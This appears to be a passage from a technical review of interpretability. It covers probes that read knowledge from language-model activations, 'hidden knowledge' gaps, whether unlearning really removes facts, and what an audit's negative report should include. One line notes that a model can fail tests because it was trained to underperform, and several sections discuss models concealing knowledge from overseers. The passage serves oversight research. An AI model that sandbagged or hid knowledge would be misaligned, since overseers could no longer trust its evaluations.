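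These tests are limited because they all use facts that people can check. Mallen and colleagues explain that if human experts couldn't answer the questions, there would be no correct answers to score the probes against. But on any such question, a simulator of a sufficiently well-informed person gives the same answer as the translator. The quirky models can therefore rule out a probe that copies someone who can add only small numbers, but not one that copies the researchers who wrote the answer key. The censored models have the same limitation, since their suppressed facts presumably came from text that people wrote.

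The tests therefore support using probes and prompts to recover information that a model conceals from one person but that another person could confirm. They provide much less evidence about recovering things a model might learn that nobody else knows. Language models learn mostly from human writing, so they may represent truth and informed human opinion in nearly the same way wherever the two agree. The two-bit example shows that the outcome then depends on which is more prominent on questions where they differ, and success on questions where they agree doesn't show which one that is.

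A closer test would use questions that nobody can answer when researchers train the probe but that later events settle, such as the result of an unfinished experiment. If the probe were more accurate than the best-informed people at the time, it couldn't simply be reproducing their beliefs. The test would still leave out tampering that never shows up in anything people observe.

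## When is it justified to say that a model does not know something?

Developers sometimes argue that a model is safe because it doesn't know something, such as how to make a virus more dangerous. The claim's meaning depends on how they tested it. Qwen3-0.6B, the small model that answered YES to every logic question, clearly fails only the first of the four common tests.

| Test | What passing means | Qwen3-0.6B on the logic questions |
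|---|---|---|
| Expression | The model gives the right answer when asked | 50% correct |
| Ranking | Its output scores favor right answers over wrong ones | AUROC 0.89 |
| Extraction | Some reader in a stated family can predict the right answer from its activations | AUROC 0.96 |
| Elicitation | Prompting or finetuning gets it to act on the right answer | 81% correct after four worked examples |

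The tests can also disagree in other ways. An untrained network encodes the answer to every logic question, but no prompt would make it give those answers reliably. One question may fail to bring a fact into the activations when another would succeed. Calderon and colleagues found that models answered reversed questions worse than direct ones, but recognized the right answer equally well when choosing from a list. A model can also fail the expression test because someone trained it to underperform.

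### Right answers that a model never gives

In a study of three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, define knowledge of a fact by ranking. They collect right and wrong answers to a question, score each one, and compute

K = share of (right, wrong) pairs in which the right answer scores higher

A model has *hidden knowledge* if a score based on its activations gives a higher average K than any score based on its output probabilities.

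One question was which company makes the Volvo B58, a bus. BMW makes an engine called the B58, and Gemma 2 9B gave "BMW" a probability of 0.76. There were two right and four wrong candidate answers, which made eight pairs of one right and one wrong answer. Scoring answers by the model's probability of generating them ranked three pairs correctly. Asking the model whether each answer was true, and scoring by the probability of "True", ranked five correctly. A linear probe on the activations ranked all eight correctly.

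The full test had about 1,700 questions on spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors. For each, the researchers sampled 1,000 answers and added the right one if it hadn't appeared. The probe, trained on other questions, beat all three output-based scores for every model and type of question. Its average K was 40% higher than that of the best output-based score, and the advantage ranged from 14% for Llama to 57% for Gemma.

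On 9% of questions, the probe ranked the right answer above every wrong one even though the model never generated it in 1,000 samples. An answer that doesn't appear in 1,000 samples probably has less than a 0.3% chance of appearing in any one sample. An overseer who relied on repeated sampling would conclude that the model didn't know these answers.

K only compares answers to the same question, so a general bias toward "True" can't explain the gap. But the probe was trained on labeled answers, and none of the output-based scores were. The definition requires the probe to beat every possible function of the output probabilities, and a trained combination of those probabilities might close some of the gap.

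### Gaps measured on two scales

Other reports of hidden knowledge compare a probe's results with the model's behavior. In a small 2026 experiment on Llama 3.1 8B, a linear probe distinguished answerable questions from unanswerable ones, such as predictions about the future, with 97.4% balanced accuracy. The model declined to answer 24.4% of the unanswerable questions and 27% of the answerable ones, so its refusals were almost useless for telling the two kinds apart.

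This doesn't show that the model would fail if someone asked whether a question had an answer. It might recognize that a question is subjective and offer an opinion anyway. The two kinds of question also came from different sources, so the probe may have relied partly on their wording.

In *Interpretability without actionability*, Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026) tested Qwen 2.5 7B on 400 medical cases, 144 of which involved a hazard such as a dangerous drug interaction. A linear probe separated hazardous from harmless cases with an AUROC of 0.982, but the model's responses flagged only 45.1% of the hazards. They call this a gap of 53 percentage points between internal knowledge and behavior.

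That subtraction mixes two scales. AUROC summarizes every threshold, while 45.1% is the catch rate at a single threshold, where the model also flagged 15.6% of the harmless cases. To compare them, suppose the model's decisions come from a threshold on an internal score, and that the scores for hazardous and harmless cases form two equally wide bell curves whose centers are d standard deviations apart. Then

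AUROC = Φ(d/√2)

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard bell-curve variable is below x. The two rates imply that d is about 0.89, which gives an AUROC of 0.73. On that assumption, the gap is about 25 points.

The probe's score may also be too high. Physicians wrote 132 of the 144 hazardous cases, while 188 of the 256 harmless ones came from real patient messages. A probe that detected only the source of each case would have an AUROC of 0.83.

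Basu and colleagues then tried to correct the model's mistakes by changing its activations. Their most successful method on Qwen fixed 19 of the 79 missed hazards but made the model miss 4 of the 65 it had correctly detected. The model therefore mostly failed this form of the elicitation test, though finetuning or worked examples might have been more effective.

### Three regimes

A probe can be more accurate than a model's answers even when the activations contain little information beyond the model's output scores. Villuri and colleagues argue that most of what researchers call hidden knowledge is of this kind. In their logic test, Qwen3-0.6B's logit margin averaged 4.6 standard deviations above the threshold for answering YES.

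Changing one number, the threshold, was enough to correct this. The new threshold that raised accuracy to 81% worked on logical structures that the team hadn't used to choose it. Setting the threshold at the median margin worked equally well and needed no labels, only the knowledge that half the conclusions were valid. If the margins for valid and invalid conclusions form two equal bell curves whose means are d standard deviations apart, the best threshold has an accuracy of Φ(d/2). The margin's AUROC of 0.887 implies a d of 1.71 and a best accuracy of 80%, so the correction achieved about as much accuracy as any single threshold could.

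Worked examples had much the same effect. With four examples, the average margin was almost exactly at the threshold and accuracy was about 81%, but the margin's AUROC had risen only from 0.880 to 0.893. Letting the model reason at length raised accuracy to 90%, which is more than a threshold can explain, so the reasoning probably added computation.

The team distinguishes three regimes in which a model's answers are no better than chance:

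| Regime | Logit margin | Linear probe | What could correct the answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miscalibrated | Ranks well | Ranks well | A new threshold |
| Concealed | Near chance | Ranks well | A method that uses the activations |
| Absent | Near chance | Near chance | Nothing these readers can supply |

The logic questions are mostly a case of miscalibration. The probe's AUROC was 0.076 higher than the margin's for the smallest model, but only 0.008 higher for an 8-billion-parameter model.

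Some failures don't fit the table. When the 4-billion-parameter model had to answer "B" for valid conclusions and "A" for invalid ones, its margin had an AUROC of 0.03 in one version of the prompt. The margin ranked nearly every pair of valid and invalid conclusions backward. Reversing the scores would fix this, but changing the threshold would not.

Part of the signal in the logic questions was also unrelated to checking logic. A probe on activations for the conclusion without the premises had an AUROC of 0.82, probably because many invalid conclusions sounded implausible. Villuri and colleagues therefore made a second test where the candidate answer gave no clue on its own. The model read a list of an ant's moves on a grid and had to say whether a stated final position was correct. Each false position was the true endpoint of another path of the same length, and a probe that saw only the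 candidate had an AUROC of exactly 0.50.

Qwen3-0.6B again answered YES every time. On paths of four to six moves, the margin had an AUROC of 0.54 and the probe 0.58, both close to chance. On paths of two or three moves, the scores were 0.59 and 0.70. The method can therefore return a negative result as well as find some concealment. But "absent" here means only that linear probes didn't find the verdict. The list of moves determines the endpoint, so the activations encode the endpoint even for the longer paths.

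The team also tested the more common design, in which a model writes its own answer and a probe predicts whether it is correct. Ten visible features of the answer, including its length and format, predicted correctness about as well as the probes or better. When two language-model judges labeled the answers, these features had an AUROC of 0.95 for the 4-billion-parameter model, compared with 0.82 for a probe. The models usually failed by writing fragments, which are visible without access to activations. When the team labeled answers by matching keywords instead, the labels depended on the answer's surface features, which made the probes look better than they were.

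These results weaken many claims of hidden knowledge, but they don't explain the gap that Gekhman and colleagues measured, because moving a threshold doesn't change a ranking. The two studies also tested different abilities. Checking a conclusion requires only information in the prompt, while naming a record label requires recall from the weights.

### Information left in the output scores

A probe is often most impressive on questions that the model gets wrong. Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026), in *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training*, show why this doesn't prove that the output scores have lost the answer. Let the right answer Z be 0 or 1 with equal probability, let the activations store Z exactly, and let the model's scores for the answers 0 and 1 be

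S = (0, Z − 2)

The second score is either −2 or −1, which is always lower than the first, so the model always answers 0 and is wrong whenever Z is 1. A probe on the activations gives the right answer in all of those cases, but so does a reader that sees only the scores, because the second score reveals Z.

A fair test therefore compares a decoder trained on the activations with one trained on the output scores, using the same errors. Ravulapalli and Chadha did this with Pythia-1.4B, which had to recall a given name's task from among six in the prompt. On 193 errors by the fully trained model, the activation decoder was right 14% of the time and the score decoder 18%, with no detectable difference in log loss. Random guessing would be right about 17% of the time. Neither decoder clearly beat that, so the result is weak evidence about what the scores retain.

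The result of a ranking test can also depend on how many scores it uses. In *What do your logits know?*, researchers asked models that process images whether a picture contained, for example, a blue sphere. The scores for "Yes" and "No" contained mostly information that affected the answer, such as how blurred the picture was. A longer list of the highest scores also revealed the sphere's size and material, which the question did not mention.

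### Has the model forgotten?

*Unlearning* is further training meant to remove particular knowledge from a model. Developers usually judge its success by the expression test, and the other tests often give a different result. *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?* (Doshi and Stickland, 2024) tested two unlearning methods and found that showing the model five examples or rewording a question could raise its accuracy more than tenfold. Training on unrelated data restored almost all the original performance. That data couldn't have taught the model the missing facts, so the knowledge must still have been in its weights.

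*Do LLMs Really Forget?* (Reisizadeh, Ruan et al., 2026) used a stronger reader than earlier evaluations. Those had trained linear probes to choose among multiple-choice answers, and by that measure an unlearning method called RMU looked robust. The new reader is a copy of the model's output matrix, retrained to generate answers from the activations at one layer. It recovered substantial information that RMU and other methods had seemed to remove. For example, one unlearned model gave 2004 as the year of a celebrity's stag party, but the reader at layer 28 produced the correct year, 2005.

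They also proved that activations can contain a fact that the output probabilities don't reveal. A language model's probabilities depend only on the differences between its output scores. If moving the activations along some direction v adds the same amount to every score, the probabilities don't change. Suppose a fact shifts the activations by an amount μ along v. Under the theorem's assumptions,

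information about the fact in the output ≤ ε² × variance of μ

where ε measures how far the effect of v is from adding a constant. At ε = 0 the output contains nothing about the fact, however much the activations do. The theorem proves that perfect concealment is possible, not that unlearning produces it.

Some suppression resembles miscalibration. In the small network studied in *Hidden not Deleted* (2026), a suppressed output could keep a useful ranking below an activation threshold, and restoring one earlier bias partly exposed that ranking. The paper doesn't claim that language models work the same way.

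Retraining is another way to test whether a model still holds knowledge that was meant to be removed. Reisizadeh and colleagues found that 75 steps of finetuning on a small part of the removed material brought much of the knowledge back. But a reader or model trained on the removed material might learn some of it afresh. *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* reduces this risk by retraining the model on some facts and testing it on others that can't be guessed from them.

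Another safeguard is to compare the unlearned model with one that never saw the material. In *Do Vision Models Truly Forget?*, Yu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) retrained image classifiers from scratch without one category. On most datasets, linear probes could still pick out images of that category with 72% to 83% accuracy. The images themselves differ, so a network can separate them without having learned the category. Only accuracy above this baseline suggests that an unlearned model has retained something. On a set of chest X-rays, one unlearning method reduced the classifier's accuracy on the category to zero, but a probe was still 94.7% accurate, 15.4 points higher than on the retrained model.

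Song, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Measure, Don't Optimize*, applied the same idea to 398 language models that other researchers had trained to forget facts about fictional authors. They asked questions that implied an author without naming one. Among the questions where the model didn't produce the name, they counted how often the Jacobian lens ranked part of it among its top ten tokens. If A is this rate, their score is

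(A_unlearned − A_reference) / (A_original − A_reference)

The reference model had never trained on those authors. A score of 0 matches the reference, and a score of 1 matches the model before unlearning. Of the 398 models, 85% had a higher rate than the reference, and the median score was 0.69.

The team then retrained a sample of the models on some of the authors and tested them on others. They gave the reference model the same retraining to measure how much was newly learned. Models with higher scores recovered faster and more completely, but the score didn't predict which facts would return. When the researchers trained models to lower the score directly, it fell, but more knowledge came back after retraining. A low score is therefore poor evidence of forgetting if the developer has optimized for it.

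Never having trained on the material is a different kind of evidence. A model's weights are computed from its training data and random choices unrelated to the fact, so the data processing inequality gives

I(fact; weights) ≤ I(fact; training data)

If the training data contains no information about a fact, neither do the weights, so no current or future method could extract it from the model, whereas a failed probe shows only that one method didn't work. The reference model in the fictional-author tests nearly meets this condition on training data, because invented details can't be deduced from other text.

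Real knowledge is harder to exclude because a filter can miss documents, and a model may infer a fact from what remains. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) tested filtering by removing material related to biological threats from the pretraining data of models with 6.9 billion parameters. It reports state-of-the-art resistance to tampering for a version that combined filtering with two other safeguards. Filtering also can't prevent someone from putting the missing information in a prompt or teaching it to the model later.

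### Does extractable information count as knowledge?

A doctor can extract a diagnosis from an X-ray, but we wouldn't say the X-ray knows the diagnosis. Philosophers have tried to define what a model would need in order to know something, beyond containing information that others can extract.

In *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* (2023), Harding proposes three conditions for saying that part of a network represents a property. The part must carry information about the property, the network must use that information, and the part must be able to misrepresent the property. The third condition excludes many cases of mere encoding. For example, layer 5 of Gemma 2 2B encodes the sum of two numbers only because it contains both numbers. It still encodes the right sum if a later layer adds them incorrectly, so layer 5 cannot misrepresent the sum.

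Levinstein and Herrmann showed in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (2023) that probes for truth could fail after simple changes to a statement, such as negating it. They left open the possibility that models have beliefs, since tracking the truth might help a model predict text. Their *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) proposed that a representation of belief should be mostly accurate, coherent across logically related statements, uniform across subjects, and used by the model in deciding what to do.

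By these standards, most of the evidence for hidden knowledge is incomplete. The probe that ranked answers about the Volvo bus was accurate, but Gekhman and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't check related facts. For example, a model that knows Paris is the capital of France should presumably also know that Paris is in France. The logic model's verdicts only partly meet the standard of use, because they changed only the model's output scores.

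One could reasonably say that a model knows something even if it needs a hint to recall it. People sometimes can't recall a name until someone gives them a hint, and we still say they knew it. Calderon and colleagues make this comparison and suggest that the right prompt may let a model recall some knowledge that seems accessible only through its activations. On this view, eliciting knowledge with prompts matters more than extracting it from activations, provided the hint doesn't supply the answer.

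An overseer doesn't always need to settle which view is right. Someone who misuses a hazardous model only needs to get the information out, so the developer should base its claim about viruses on tests of whether the information can be extracted or elicited. But calling a model's false statement a lie requires evidence of what the model believes, and a probe's accuracy alone doesn't provide that.

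### What a negative report should include

A probe's failure is weak evidence that other methods would fail too, so a useful negative report states what the probe could have found. In *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, for example, Han, Kim and Jeon (2026) tested whether activations at the end of a multiple-choice question already revealed which of four options the model would choose. Before looking at the result, they added an artificial signal for the chosen option to the activations. Their probe recovered this signal with 100% accuracy at full strength and 88% at one tenth strength. On the unaltered activations it was 26.6% accurate, compared with 25% for guessing.

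One team reported that a signal was "not detected" rather than absent. In an earlier attempt, their probe had failed to recover an artificial signal adequately, so they treated that attempt as uninformative. In another experiment, some probes ended training with a higher loss than they started with, and the team drew no conclusion about the activations.

An artificial signal is a limited control because researchers choose its form, while the model might store the same information nonlinearly or across several tokens. It helps to test the same kind of reader on a model known to have the information, such as the original model before unlearning.

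The following report combines these practices. The model and all the numbers are invented. In the example, the developers had tried to remove facts about 200 fictional authors from the model.

The auditors did not detect the removed facts in the unlearned model. They trained two kinds of reader, linear probes and neural networks with 256 hidden units, to tell right answers from wrong ones using the last token's activations at each of 32 layers. They used 160 of the authors for training and validation and the other 40 for testing. The reader that did best on the validation data had a test AUROC of 0.52, with a 95% interval of 0.48 to 0.56. Readers trained in the same way scored 0.53 on a model that had never seen the authors and 0.93 on the original model. The auditors also planted a signal for the right answer in the unlearned model's activations. The readers scored 0.84 when the signal had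 one tenth of the strength measured in the original model and 0.54 when it had one hundredth, so the audit could have missed a signal that weak. The unlearned model's own output scores ranked right answers above wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.51. Its accuracy stayed below 3% when the auditors reworded the questions, gave five worked examples and allowed written reasoning. After 500 steps of finetuning on the first 160 authors, accuracy on the other 40 was 4%, the same as for the model that had never seen them. The auditors did not test readers that combine several tokens or try longer finetuning.
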